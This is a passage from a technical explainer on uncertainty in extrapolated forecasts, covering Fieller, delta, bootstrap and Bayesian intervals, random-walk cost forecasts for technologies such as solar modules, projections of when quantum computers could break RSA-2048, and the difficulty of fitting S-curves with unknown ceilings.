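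The delta interval is symmetric on the logarithmic scale, although errors in the slope have asymmetric effects. Its upper limit is about 620 billion, so it excludes inputs between 620 billion and 3.1 trillion that are compatible with the data by Fieller's test. At the lower end, it includes inputs that the test rejects. Greenwell and Schubert Kabban point out that the Fieller interval reduces to the delta interval when g is zero. As a rough rule, the two nearly agree when g is below about 0.05. In the running example, g is only just above 0.05 and the upper limits look similar as exponents (11.8 and 12.5), but the Fieller limit is five times the delta limit.

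Opinions differ on how much the shortcut matters in practice. *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018) reports simulations with 10,000 data sets for each case and samples of 20 to 2,000 observations. With 50 observations or fewer, Fieller's interval seemed more accurate in some cases, but the other intervals did about as well, especially after a correction for bias. The paper therefore recommends the corrected delta method for its simplicity. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, also found the approximation very good when the denominator varies little relative to its size.

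Economists have found cases where that condition fails. Hirschberg and Lye used 76 quarters of data to estimate the unemployment rate at which inflation in Australia would hold steady. Their estimate, 5.4%, is the ratio of two regression coefficients, and the one in the denominator is only 2.2 standard errors from zero, so g is about 0.8. The delta method gives a 95% interval of 3.1% to 7.7%, while Fieller's method gives −10.1% to 6.9%. Unemployment cannot be negative, so the Fieller interval puts no useful lower limit on the rate.

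The delta method is safer for forward projections. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) uses it to put intervals around the predicted performance of larger AI models. In the running example, it would be exact for a forward projection because the score at a given input is a linear function of the intercept and the slope. It becomes approximate, and less reliable, when the calculation divides by the slope.

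### When the interval has no upper end

Suppose testing had stopped after the third test, with scores of 10, 16 and 19. The fitted slope is 4.5, R² is 0.96 and the line reaches 60 at an input of 10^11. The standard error of the slope is 0.87 and the multiplier for three points is 12.7, so the 95% interval for the slope runs from −6.5 to 15.5. This interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with a flat line, even though the fitted line would appear to fit well on a chart.

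Fieller's test now rejects no input above about 6,600 (10^3.8) or below about 10^−5.8. The low inputs remain because a line that slopes downwards would reach 60 far to the left of the data. If more input cannot lower the score, we can ignore them, which leaves an interval with a lower limit of about 6,600 and no upper limit.

| Tests used | R² | Slope, with 95% interval | Estimated requirement | 95% Fieller interval |
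|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three | 0.96 | 4.5 (−6.5 to 15.5) | 10^11.0 | above 10^3.8, no upper end |
| First four | 0.97 | 5.4 (2.6 to 8.2) | 10^9.3 | 10^6.6 to 10^17.6 |
| All five | 0.98 | 5.1 (3.8 to 6.4) | 10^9.8 | 10^8.1 to 10^12.5 |

R² barely changes from one row to the next, while the upper limit goes from infinity to 10^17.6 and then to 10^12.5.

The interval has no upper limit because, at this level of confidence, the data cannot rule out slopes arbitrarily close to zero, and so cannot rule out any requirement as too large. This does not mean that the requirement is infinite or that the target is out of reach. In the formula, g exceeds 1 exactly when the slope's interval includes zero, which makes the denominator 1 − g negative.

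The confidence interval for a ratio can also include every possible value. Schweder and Hjort (2002), in *Frequentist Analogues of Priors and Posteriors*, describe how economists estimated the weight of the interest rate relative to the exchange rate in an index of Norway's monetary conditions. The weight could not be negative, and its 95% interval ran from zero to infinity. Schweder and Hjort call this "an embarrassing conceptual problem", since an interval that contains every possible value is certain to be right and deserves 100% confidence rather than 95%.

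The usual reply is that the 95% describes the method, not any single interval. Von Luxburg and Franz (2007) prove in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* that, for normally distributed data, Fieller's sets contain the true ratio in exactly the stated share of repeated samples. The unbounded sets count towards that share.

Schweder and Hjort prefer to report the limits at every confidence level, not just 95%. Some of those limits for the five tests are below.

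| Confidence level | Fieller interval for the required input |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10^9.3 to 10^10.3 |
| 80% | 10^8.8 to 10^11.0 |
| 95% | 10^8.1 to 10^12.5 |
| 99% | 10^7.2 to 10^16.8 |
| 99.9% | above 10^5.7, no upper end |

At a high enough confidence level, even the full data set gives an interval with no upper limit. The first three tests alone give an 80% interval that has an upper limit, but it runs from 10^7.3 to 10^25.5.

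Gleser and Hwang (1987), in *The Nonexistence of 100(1 − α)% Confidence Sets*, proved that for inverse regression no interval that always has two finite limits can have both a finite expected length and a guaranteed confidence level above zero. For example, five noisy tests cannot distinguish a true slope of 0.001 from a slope of zero, yet with a slope of 0.001 the requirement for a distant target is beyond any limit a forecaster would think to write down. A method that always gives finite limits will therefore miss it nearly every time. As Franz explains, the delta method never returns an unbounded interval, so its true confidence level can be far below the stated one when the denominator is close to zero.

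In the three-test example, the delta method with the large-sample multiplier of 1.96 gives a misleading interval of 10^7.2 to 10^14.8. This interval is wide but still looks informative, and it doesn't show that the data are compatible with no upward trend. The proper multiplier of 12.7 gives 10^−13.5 to 10^35.5, which is clearly too wide to be a useful forecast.

Fieller's method keeps its coverage guarantee only if the forecaster publishes the intervals with no upper limit as well as the finite ones. Greenwell and Schubert Kabban advise using the interval only when the slope differs significantly from zero, but Tsao (1998) showed that, under some conditions, the minimum coverage of such intervals is zero when only the finite ones are counted.

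### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates an interval by refitting the line many times instead of using a formula. From n data points, a computer draws n at random with replacement, so some points appear more than once and others not at all. It fits a line to this resampled copy, records the requirement and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the recorded values form a percentile interval. The method is popular for AI scaling laws because it doesn't assume that errors follow a bell curve and it works for complicated formulas.

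With three points there are only 27 possible draws, all equally likely. In three of them the same point comes up three times, and no line can be fitted. Six contain all three points and give the original requirement of 10^11.0. The other 18 contain two different points, one of them twice, so the line runs through both. The requirement is then 10^8.3, 10^11.1 or 10^15.7, depending on the pair.

The percentile interval from the usable draws is therefore 10^8.3 to 10^15.7. Each limit is the requirement from a line through only two points, which leaves no residuals to measure the noise. None of the resampled lines is flat or falling, because the three scores happened to rise at each step, so the bootstrap cannot detect what Fieller's method detected. Four points are not much better, since 84 of the 256 possible draws contain only two different points and another four contain only one.

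An alternative is to keep the inputs fixed and resample the residuals, adding them back to the fitted scores at random. Every resampled copy has the full range of inputs. But residuals are smaller than the true errors, and the percentile interval has no equivalent of the t multiplier, so the interval is too narrow. With the five tests, the standard error of the slope is 0.32 instead of 0.41, and the 95% interval is roughly ±0.6 instead of ±1.3.

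Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, observes that people use the bootstrap for small samples and classical formulas for large ones. He considers this backward because percentile intervals are too narrow for small samples.

The bootstrap can also go wrong with hundreds of data points if the fitting procedure is at fault. Hoffmann and colleagues' paper on training language models gave an interval roughly 0.001 wide for the exponent that relates the best model size to computing power. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that intervals that narrow would require more than 600,000 experiments, when Hoffmann's team had probably run fewer than 500. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the data from the published chart, bootstrapped the fit again, and found an interval about 0.045 wide. Its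 estimate of the exponent, about 0.50, agreed with the original.

The narrow interval reappeared when the fit to each resampled copy started from the answer already found for the full data. An optimiser that starts at a good answer may hardly move, so the fits to all the copies seem to agree. The width of the interval matters for long extrapolations. Six orders of magnitude from the pivot, an interval 0.045 wide corresponds to a factor of 1.9 in model size, and one 0.001 wide corresponds to about 1.4%.

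Like the delta method, the ordinary bootstrap has the defect of always returning finite limits for inverse projections. Franz describes a remedy from the statistician Hwang, which is to bootstrap the quantity in Fieller's test, the gap between line and target divided by its standard error, and keep the candidate values that the test does not reject. The resulting interval can have no upper limit. This does not make the bootstrap reliable for a sample of three, since there are still only ten different combinations of points to draw.

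### Bayesian intervals

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the forecaster believes about the slope and the other unknowns before seeing the data. Updating the prior with the data gives a posterior distribution, and a 95% interval contains 95% of the posterior probability. A forecaster who accepts the prior can say that the requirement has a 95% chance of lying inside this interval, which a confidence interval does not allow.

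A flat prior, which favours no particular slope or intercept, gives the same limits as Fieller's for the five tests. With the first three tests, it gives a 6% probability that the true slope is negative. A line that never rises to the target counts as an infinite requirement. Because 6% is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval should leave above its upper limit, that limit is infinite here too.

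Most forecasters would reject a flat prior. They would assume that more input does not make the score worse, and perhaps that the slope of such a system is never below some minimum. With three tests, that assumption determines the upper limit.

| Slopes the prior rules out | Upper limit from the first three tests |
|---|---|
| None | infinite |
| Below 0 | 10^36 |
| Below 2 | 10^19 |
| Below 3 | 10^15 |

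Every row uses the same data, so the upper limit falls by 21 orders of magnitude between the second row and the last because of a prior judgement about how shallow the slope could be. The prior matters much less with all five tests. Ruling out slopes below 2 then lowers the upper limit by only about a quarter, because the data already make such slopes very unlikely.

A prior can also affect the answer even when it isn't placed on the slope. *A Dynamic Approach to Linear Statistical Calibration* (Rivers and Boone, 2014) reviews two Bayesian treatments of inverse problems. In 1970, Hoadley put a prior on the unknown input, and centring that prior on the tested inputs gives the same estimate as swapping the axes. In 1981, Hunter and Lamboy instead put a flat prior on the predicted result, and their approximate posterior is a bell curve centred on the ordinary estimate. Hoadley's prior makes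 sense for an instrument that measures things similar to those used to calibrate it. For a target nearly six orders of magnitude beyond the largest test, using it means assuming that the answer is probably close to the data, when the forecaster has reason to believe the opposite.

Slopes measured in similar systems, or a theory, would be better grounds for a prior. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory for language models whose performance depends on the amount of training data. It predicts the exponent from two rates: how quickly the correlation between words fades with the distance between them, and how quickly the next word becomes easier to predict as the context grows. The exponent is the second rate divided by twice the first, with nothing fitted to the scaling curve. The predictions closely matched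 training runs on two collections of text. The theory assumes that the model quickly learns to use the available context, which the team expects not to be true of shallow networks. A forecaster could centre a prior on such a prediction, but the prior would have to be wide enough to allow for that assumption failing.

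## Forecasting technologies when shocks accumulate

Standard regression intervals treat the error in each data point as independent of the others. That is reasonable for five separate tests, but less so for the price of a technology from one year to the next. If a shortage of raw materials makes solar panels more expensive this year, next year's price will probably start from the higher level instead of dropping back to the old trend line. A forecast that ignores how these shocks accumulate looks more certain than it should.

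### Two models of the same trend

Let y_t be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost in year t. A fixed trend has the form

y_t = a + μt + e_t

where μ is the slope (−0.10 is a fall of about 10% a year) and e_t is a random error that affects only year t. The alternative is a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Each value is now the previous year's value plus an average change μ (the drift) and a shock n_t. The shocks add up, so one unusual year shifts every later value.

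A fixed-trend model forecasts that the next value will return to the line, however far away the latest one was, while a random walk with drift extends the slope from the latest value. The two models also estimate the slope differently. In a random walk, the estimated drift is the average of the past changes. The values in between cancel out, so this average equals the total change from the first value to the last, divided by the number of changes.

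Suppose the five scores in the running example (10, 16, 19, 27 and 30) came from one system in five successive years, rather than from tests at five levels of input. The fixed trend rises by 5.1 points a year and reaches 61.2 six years after the last measurement. The random walk has a drift of (30 − 10)/4, or 5 points a year, and reaches 60 in the same year. The two forecasts are close, but their uncertainties are very different.

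### How the error grows with the horizon

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Doyne Farmer and François Lafond split the error of a random-walk forecast into two parts. For a forecast τ years ahead,

error = τ·(μ − μ̂) + (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_τ)

where μ̂ is the estimated drift and the n's are the shocks between now and the target year. A wrong slope adds the same error every year, so the first part grows in proportion to τ. The second part is the sum of shocks that have not happened yet.

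Let K be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. If they are independent, τ of them add up to a total with variance K²τ. The estimated drift is an average of m past changes, so its variance is K²/m, and multiplying the drift's error by τ multiplies that variance by τ². The expected squared error is therefore

K²·(τ + τ²/m)

For a forecast 20 years ahead from five past changes, the two terms are 20 and 80, so four-fifths of the expected squared error comes from error in the slope. The terms are equal when τ = m, and the slope accounts for more than half of the expected squared error when the forecast horizon is longer than the record.

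The forecaster has to estimate K from the same m changes. Dividing the squared error by the estimated K² instead of the true K² raises its expected value by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). This factor is 2 for five changes and close to 1 for thirty. With three changes it is infinite, because the estimate of K can easily be far too small.

| Past changes m | Horizon τ | Shocks, τ | Slope, τ²/m | Typical error, in multiples of the estimated K |
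|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 14 |
| 16 | 20 | 20 | 25 | 7.2 |
| 33 | 20 | 20 | 12 | 5.9 |

Even an endless record would leave a typical error of 4.5 K at 20 years, because the future shocks would remain.

In the running example, the four changes (6, 3, 8 and 3) have a standard deviation of 2.45. For a forecast six years ahead, τ + τ²/m is 6 + 9 = 15, so the standard error is 2.45 × √15, or 9.5. With the t multiplier of 3.18, the 95% prediction interval is 60 ± 30, compared with 61 ± 11 for the fixed trend from the same scores.

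We cannot tell from these scores which model is right. Under a fixed trend, one high value makes the change before it too large and the change after it too small. The changes in the example alternate in this way, but four changes are too few to tell this pattern from chance. Most of the price records that Farmer and Lafond collected were also too short for formal tests. The two researchers preferred the random walk partly because its forecasts were more accurate on average, especially at short horizons.

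### Testing the formula on past technologies

Farmer and Lafond started with cost records for 66 technologies, including chemicals, electronics, energy, household goods and food, and kept 53. They then made hindcasts, forecasts from a past date that use only the data available by then. For every possible starting year, they estimated the drift from the latest five changes and forecast each later year in the record, up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. Some technologies have much more volatile costs than others, so Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the estimated K before pooling the errors.

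The squared errors grew with the horizon roughly in proportion to τ + τ²/m, as the formula predicts. But they were about twice as large as the formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond attributed the excess to correlation between successive changes, since a year in which costs fall unusually fast tends to come before another one. They modelled this by carrying part of each shock into the next year's change:

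y_t − y_(t−1) = μ + v_t + θ·v_(t−1)

Here v_t is a new shock and θ is the fraction carried over. With θ at 0.63, the model matched the size of the errors at nearly all horizons from one to 20 years. The distribution of the pooled errors was also close to the predicted t-distribution. The 6,391 forecasts overlap heavily, so they provide less evidence than 6,391 independent forecasts would. To allow for this, the team simulated thousands of data sets with the same overlaps. The real errors deviated from the prediction no more than the simulated ones.

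This is good evidence for how errors grow with the horizon, but weaker evidence for why they are as large as they are. Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it matched the errors. When they estimated θ separately for each technology, the average was about 0.25, and the distribution predicted with that value failed the same test. Some of the excess error may have another cause, such as slopes that change over time.

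Lengthening the window from four changes to 16 reduced the errors about as much as the formula predicts, so the older data still held useful information about the slope. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. Across the 53 technologies, K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, so a drift of −0.10 corresponds to a K of about 0.10, and a drift of −0.50 to about 0.40.

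Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that showed no statistically significant improvement over their full records, including crude oil, petrol, maize and nuclear electricity (whose cost rose). A forecaster halfway through one of those records could not have known how it would end. If a technology's costs fell for ten years and then climbed back, it could fail the significance test, and its worst forecasts would be missing from the hindcasts. Even the technologies that passed tended to improve more slowly than forecast at horizons beyond about 11 years. The error distribution therefore suits technologies already known to improve over the long run, and it probably understates the risk for a young technology with a few good years behind it.

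### Cost against time or against production

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) compared Moore's law (cost against time) with Wright's law (cost against cumulative production) on 51 technologies, nearly all from the same set of 53. For Wright's law, it modeled the yearly change in log cost as a coefficient ω times the yearly change in log cumulative production, plus a shock, so shocks accumulate here too.

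The comparison gave Wright's law an advantage by treating future production as known. Even so, Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law, mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts. Their forecasts usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

The laws coincide when cumulative production grows steadily, which it usually does because adding up annual production smooths out the fluctuations. Lafond and colleagues show that if production grows at an average logarithmic rate g, the variance of growth in cumulative production is about tanh(g/2) times the variance of growth in production, where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. For growth of 10% a year, this factor is only 5%. Cumulative production then grows at a nearly constant rate, so knowing it adds little to a forecast based on time alone.

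Steady growth also makes ω harder to estimate, just as closely spaced inputs make the slope of a regression line harder to estimate. Errors in ω matter more if production speeds up. If cumulative production has grown steadily and then grows twice as fast, the slope term in the squared error quadruples. For five past changes and a 20-year horizon, it rises from 80 to 320. A government that uses Wright's law to predict the effect of a large production drive should therefore expect a wide margin of error.

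The choice between Wright's law and Moore's law matters a great deal if production growth changes. Lafond and colleagues estimate that the log price of solar modules falls by 0.38 for each unit increase in log cumulative production, which has grown by 0.32 a year. Together, these imply that the log price falls by 0.12 a year, the same rate they estimate directly from prices. If growth in cumulative production halved, Wright's law would put the median price after ten years at 55% of today's, while Moore's law would still put it at 30%. Wright's law is the better guide only if production causes costs to fall. Lafond and colleagues consider the correlation between production and costs well established but not the causation, since lower prices also lead people to buy more.

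### The solar forecast from 2013

Farmer and Lafond applied their method to solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. From 33 yearly changes they estimated a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. The median forecast for 2030 is therefore 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or about $0.15 in 2013 dollars.

They put the probability that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 at about 5%. With θ at 0.63, the standard error of the log price after 17 years is 1.03. The median forecast is 1.7 below the starting point, or 1.65 standard errors, and 5% of a normal distribution lies more than that distance above its median. Without the correction from the hindcasts, which allows for correlated shocks, the standard error would be 0.76 and the probability only about 1%.

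For 2026, the same calculation gives a median of $0.22 and a 95% interval from $0.04 to $1.21. Any price in this range would be consistent with the forecast, even one well above the 2013 price. A single technology is therefore a weak test of the method, and the pooled hindcasts are a better one.

Using a record of 41 years instead of 34, Lafond and colleagues later estimated a drift of −0.12, 0.02 steeper than the first estimate. A revision of that size is unremarkable, because the first estimate had a standard error of 0.15/√33, or 0.026, even without allowing for correlated shocks. Applying the new drift to the 2013 price would still lower the median forecast for 2030 by 30%, to about $0.10.

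### Forecasting a quantum computer that can break RSA-2048

RSA-2048 is a widely used encryption scheme whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring a number 2,048 binary digits long. A large enough quantum computer could factor it with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. Quantum computers store information in qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. Qubits are prone to errors, so error correction combines many physical qubits into one more reliable logical qubit.

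*Forecasting timelines of quantum computing* (Sevilla and Riedel, 2020) extrapolated trends in the number of physical qubits and the error rate of two-qubit operations to estimate when more capable quantum computers might exist. The data covered 39 computers with superconducting qubits, built between 2007 and 2020. For each trend, Sevilla and Riedel kept only the systems that had set a new record and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of their values.

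Sevilla and Riedel then combined the two lines into an index that estimates how many logical qubits a machine could support. Their formula requires about 4,000 physical qubits for each logical qubit at an error rate of 0.1% and about 47,000 at 0.5%, and the number grows without limit as the rate approaches 1%. They took 4,100 logical qubits as the requirement for breaking RSA-2048, which means about 16 million physical qubits at an error rate of 0.1%.

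To get intervals, they used the bootstrap with 1,000 resampled copies of the data.

| Milestone | Index | Median date | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proof of fault-tolerant computing | 1 | early 2030 | early 2026 to early 2033 |
| Breaking RSA-2048 | 4,100 | early 2050 | mid-2039 to mid-2058 |

They concluded from these that, if the exponential trends continued, there was less than a 5% chance that a machine able to break RSA-2048 would exist before 2039. They described this as a starting point for their beliefs, not a full statement of them.

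The intervals rest on very few points. In a typical resampled copy, only 11 systems set a record for qubits and six for the error rate. With samples this small, the bootstrap tends to give intervals that are too narrow. The model also treats the scatter as independent noise around a fixed line. Sevilla and Riedel found this noise negligible next to the uncertainty in the slopes. They would have preferred a random walk with drift, but had too few values of the index to fit one. As a rough guide, with a 13-year record and a 30-year horizon, the terms in Farmer and Lafond's formula are 30 for the shocks and 69 for the slope, so accumulating shocks would contribute nearly a third of the expected squared error.

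The choice of data also affected the forecast. Using only systems from 2014 onwards, when machines with more than two superconducting qubits appeared, moved the early end of the interval much closer to the present. Fitting all the systems instead of only the record-setting ones made the forecast far more pessimistic.

Sevilla and Riedel checked the model by fitting it to earlier data and forecasting the years up to 2019. Nine of ten results fell inside their 90% intervals, but this is little evidence for the accuracy of a forecast 30 years ahead, because the test forecasts extended at most four years and many of the intervals were very wide. For example, the interval for 2019 from data up to 2015 ran from 0.0000004 to 0.16 logical qubits, and the actual figure was 0.006.

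Quantum hardware in 2026 is still far from being able to break RSA-2048. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) note in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* that a machine without error correction can carry out thousands of operations, while breaking RSA-2048 takes billions. The forecast interval for the first milestone began only in 2026, so it is too early to say whether the hardware trend has held, but the requirement for breaking RSA-2048 has already changed.

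### When the target moves

Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, designed a computation that needs 1,399 logical qubits, about a third of the 4,100 that Sevilla and Riedel had assumed. He estimated that it would run on fewer than one million physical qubits, down from the 20 million that he and Martin Ekerå had estimated in 2019. Both estimates made the same hardware assumptions, including an error rate of 0.1%, but the running time rose from eight hours to just under a week.

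The reduction came from better algorithms and error correction. Researchers had widely assumed that arithmetic with a 2,048-bit number needs at least 2,048 logical qubits. In 2024, Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher found a way to use fewer by working with small remainders, but it required a huge number of operations. Gidney cut that number more than a hundredfold. He also stored idle logical qubits in a denser form that takes 430 physical qubits each, compared with 1,352 for active ones. Sevilla and Riedel's index assumes about 4,000 at the same error rate, partly because it sets a stricter limit on errors. Their target and their conversion from physical to logical qubits were therefore out of date within five years.

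If the number of qubits doubled every two years and the error rate stayed at 0.1%, a twentyfold reduction in the target number of qubits would bring the projected date forward by 8.6 years. Sevilla and Riedel called their model optimistic because it assumed steady exponential progress in hardware, but it also kept the target fixed, which was pessimistic. Their intervals included no uncertainty about the target.

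Gidney saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing his hardware assumptions. Later estimates fit that view. Sharma and Lau (2026), in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, kept his hardware model and reduced the running time, but their smallest published layout for that model still needs almost a million qubits. Much lower estimates come from different designs. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) uses another family of error-correcting codes, and Pappalardo and colleagues use cat qubits, which are superconducting qubits that naturally resist one of the two main kinds of error.

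| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | square grid, 0.1% errors |
| Gidney, 2025 | under 1 million | under a week | same |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, February 2026 | under 100,000 | about a month | different codes, 0.1% errors |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.1 days | cat qubits |
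| Sharma and Lau, November 2026 | 997,000 | 2.7 days | same as Gidney |

The lowest figure in the table, 22,593 qubits, depends on hardware that no one has yet built. It requires cat qubits that go about 100 years between errors of the kind they resist, far longer than anyone has measured. If they went only an hour between such errors, the estimate would double to about 45,000 qubits. The figures therefore do not form a single downward trend. The fall from 20 million to one million is a like-for-like improvement, but the fall from one million to 22,593 comes partly from assuming better qubits.

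A count of qubits also leaves out time. Sharma and Lau estimate that the circuit that takes 2.7 days on Gidney's model would take 29 years on one neutral-atom design. Another of their circuits uses more than three times as many qubits and would finish in 16 hours on Gidney's model. A forecaster has to set a time limit for the computation before estimating when a machine could do it.

Elliptic-curve cryptography is also at risk. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, estimate that fewer than half a million physical qubits could break the 256-bit elliptic-curve keys that protect Bitcoin, nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates. A forecast of when quantum computers will threaten encryption in general may therefore need an earlier date than a forecast for RSA-2048.

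Fitting a second trend line to the falling requirement and forecasting from where it meets the rising hardware line is risky, because the requirement may not keep falling. Suppose the best machine is four orders of magnitude short of the target and its number of qubits doubles every two years. With a fixed target, the wait is 27 years. If the target falls twentyfold once and then stays fixed, the wait is 18 years. If it keeps falling at the 2019 to 2025 rate, a factor of 20 every six years, the wait is 11 years. The 11-year figure assumes several more years of cuts like Gidney's, although he could not see how to cut the requirement by even another factor of ten on the same hardware.

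## When the straight line is the wrong curve

Every interval calculated from a fit depends on the fitted formula being right. If the true relationship in the running example bends somewhere beyond the largest test, the Fieller interval of 10^8.1 to 10^12.5 can miss the requirement, and more tests in the range already tested may narrow the interval without correcting it.

### Three formulas for the same five tests

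At least two other formulas suit the running data. One is a power law, fitted as a straight line through the logarithms of the scores:

log10(y) = 1.042 + 0.118·log10(x)

The other is an S-curve, which rises slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as it approaches a ceiling. With the ceiling set at 50, the least-squares fit is

y = 50/(1 + e^(−0.443·(log10(x) − 2.91)))

| Formula | R² | Score at 100,000 | Score at 10 million | Input for a score of 60 |
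|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic line | 0.98 | 35.7 | 45.9 | 10^9.8 |
| Power law | 0.94 | 42.9 | 74.0 | 10^6.2 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 50 | 0.98 | 35.8 | 43.0 | never reached |

The five tests barely distinguish the straight line from the S-curve, with sums of squared residuals of 5.1 and 5.8 respectively. If the power law is wrong, a sixth test at 100,000 would probably show it, because the power law's prediction there is seven points above the others. But the line and the S-curve differ by only 0.1 points at that size. Even at 10 million, a thousand times the largest test so far, they are just three points apart.

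The Fieller interval for the power law runs from 10^5.0 to 10^9.0. It barely overlaps the interval for the straight line, and neither interval contains the other formula's estimate. A forecaster who publishes only one of these intervals has accounted for the noise in the scores but not for the choice of formula, which matters more here.

The ceiling of 50 was arbitrary, so the table below repeats the fit with others.

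| Ceiling | Sum of squared residuals | Input for a score of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 5.5 | never reached |
| 40 | 4.7 | never reached |
| 50 | 5.8 | never reached |
| 70 | 7.7 | 10^9.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 10^7.8 |
| None | 12.0 | 10^6.7 |

Without a ceiling, this S-curve turns into a power law. The requirement in the last row is higher than the 10^6.2 above because this fit minimises errors in the scores instead of in their logarithms. The curves with ceilings of 70 and 100 reach 60 sooner than the straight line does because they are still getting steeper at the largest test.

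The best-fitting S-curve has a ceiling of about 40, which would put the target out of reach. But fitting the curve and its ceiling takes three parameters, so five tests leave only two degrees of freedom for estimating the noise. An approximate 95% test would reject a ceiling only if its sum of squared residuals exceeded about 48. Every row is well below that threshold, so the data are compatible with both a ceiling just above the best score and no ceiling at all.

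### Why early data hide the ceiling

The most common S-curve is the logistic curve, which solves the equation

dy/dt = k·y·(1 − y/L)

Here L is the ceiling and k is the initial growth rate. While y is small compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and y grows exponentially. This damping term shrinks as y rises, and growth is fastest at the inflection point, where y is half of L.

Armstrong's *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* attributes the difficulty to having to measure the damping in data that show hardly any. As y climbs from 1% to 5% of the ceiling, the growth rate falls only from 0.99k to 0.95k. Three perfect measurements of an exact logistic curve would still be enough to find the ceiling, but small errors can change the result greatly. If measurements at equal time intervals are 1, 2 and 3.9, the ceiling is 40. If the last value is 3.8, the ceiling is 20, and if it is 3.95, the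 ceiling is 80. An error of under 3%, from 3.9 to 4, makes the growth purely exponential, with no ceiling.

Real damping need not follow the logistic formula. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the damping term stays at exactly 1 until y reaches half the ceiling, then falls in a straight line to zero. Below the halfway point the curve is a pure exponential, so even unlimited perfect data from that stretch contains no information about the ceiling. Something similar can happen when a new product spreads. The first buyers are enthusiasts, and if the majority behave differently, early sales reveal little about how many others will buy. The team also simulated two epidemics in populations with different immunity and incubation times. The case counts matched for 18 days and then diverged widely.

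In simulations, a fit to an S-curve becomes reliable only late in the curve, even when the forecaster has the right formula. Crozier, in *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, generated noisy points from an S-curve and refitted the curve as each new point arrived. The fit was still wrong with more than 40 points, well into the steep middle section, and became accurate only once the data began to level off.

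In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, Cook used a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and its midpoint at time 0. He drew 16 random time points from a chosen range, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and set out to repeat the fit 1,000 times.

| Times covered | Fitted ceilings (true value 1) |
|---|---|
| −5 to −2 | fitting failed |
| −5 to 0 | fitting failed |
| −5 to 2 | 0.83 to 1.70 |
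| −5 to 3 | 0.90 to 1.18 |

Adding more points narrowed the range in the last two cases but did not rescue the first two. Part of the trouble is that the noise is large compared with the early values, since the curve has reached only 0.12 at time −2. But there is a more basic reason. Far below the ceiling, a logistic curve with its midpoint at t₀ is approximately

y = L·e^(k·(t − t₀))

Well before its midpoint t₀, a logistic curve with ceiling L and growth rate k is approximately L·exp(k(t − t₀)), which is a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Doubling L and moving the midpoint later by 0.69/k leaves this approximation unchanged. Early data can therefore determine k, but not whether the ceiling is low and close or high and further off.

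Sandberg and colleagues sampled five noisy points from the first half of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, and used a Bayesian method to estimate the ceiling. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate was 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. This is less encouraging than it looks, because their prior for the ceiling was uniform between 0 and 2, so its mean was already the correct value of 1 before they used any data.

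When an S-curve fit does return an answer, it tends to be biased. Sandberg and colleagues found that early fits often put the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. In one simulated epidemic, each later forecast also put the inflection point later, until the actual inflection at about day 20. They suggest treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to expect strong resistance to growth early and little more later.

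The implied ceiling also depends on the type of S-curve. A review of forecasting methods, *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), divides S-curves into symmetric, asymmetric and flexible ones. The symmetric logistic curve has its inflection point, where growth is fastest, at half the ceiling, while the asymmetric Gompertz curve has it at about 37% of the ceiling. If growth has just peaked with the measured quantity at 100, the logistic curve implies a ceiling of 200 and the Gompertz curve one of 272.

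### Leaving out a floor or plateau

Falling quantities often level off above zero. On a logarithmic axis, the early part of such a decline can look straight, and a line fitted to it will eventually pass below the level where the decline stops. The error floor in AI scaling laws is one such level.

Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO*, measured this bias in a simulation. They were studying how long AI search engines keep citing the same web sources. In their simulated data, the share of sources that an engine cites again after Δ days is

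0.21 + 0.39·0.9^Δ

so it falls towards a plateau of 0.21. They fitted two formulas to records of 6 to 21 days and projected each to day 28, when the true share is 0.23. One was a straight line through the logarithms, and the other was a curve that allowed for a plateau.

| Length of record | Straight line: median projection ÷ true value | Plateau curve: central 95% of projections ÷ true value |
|---|---|---|
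| 6 days | 0.48 | 0.28 to 1.94 |
| 21 days | 0.77 | 0.83 to 1.16 |

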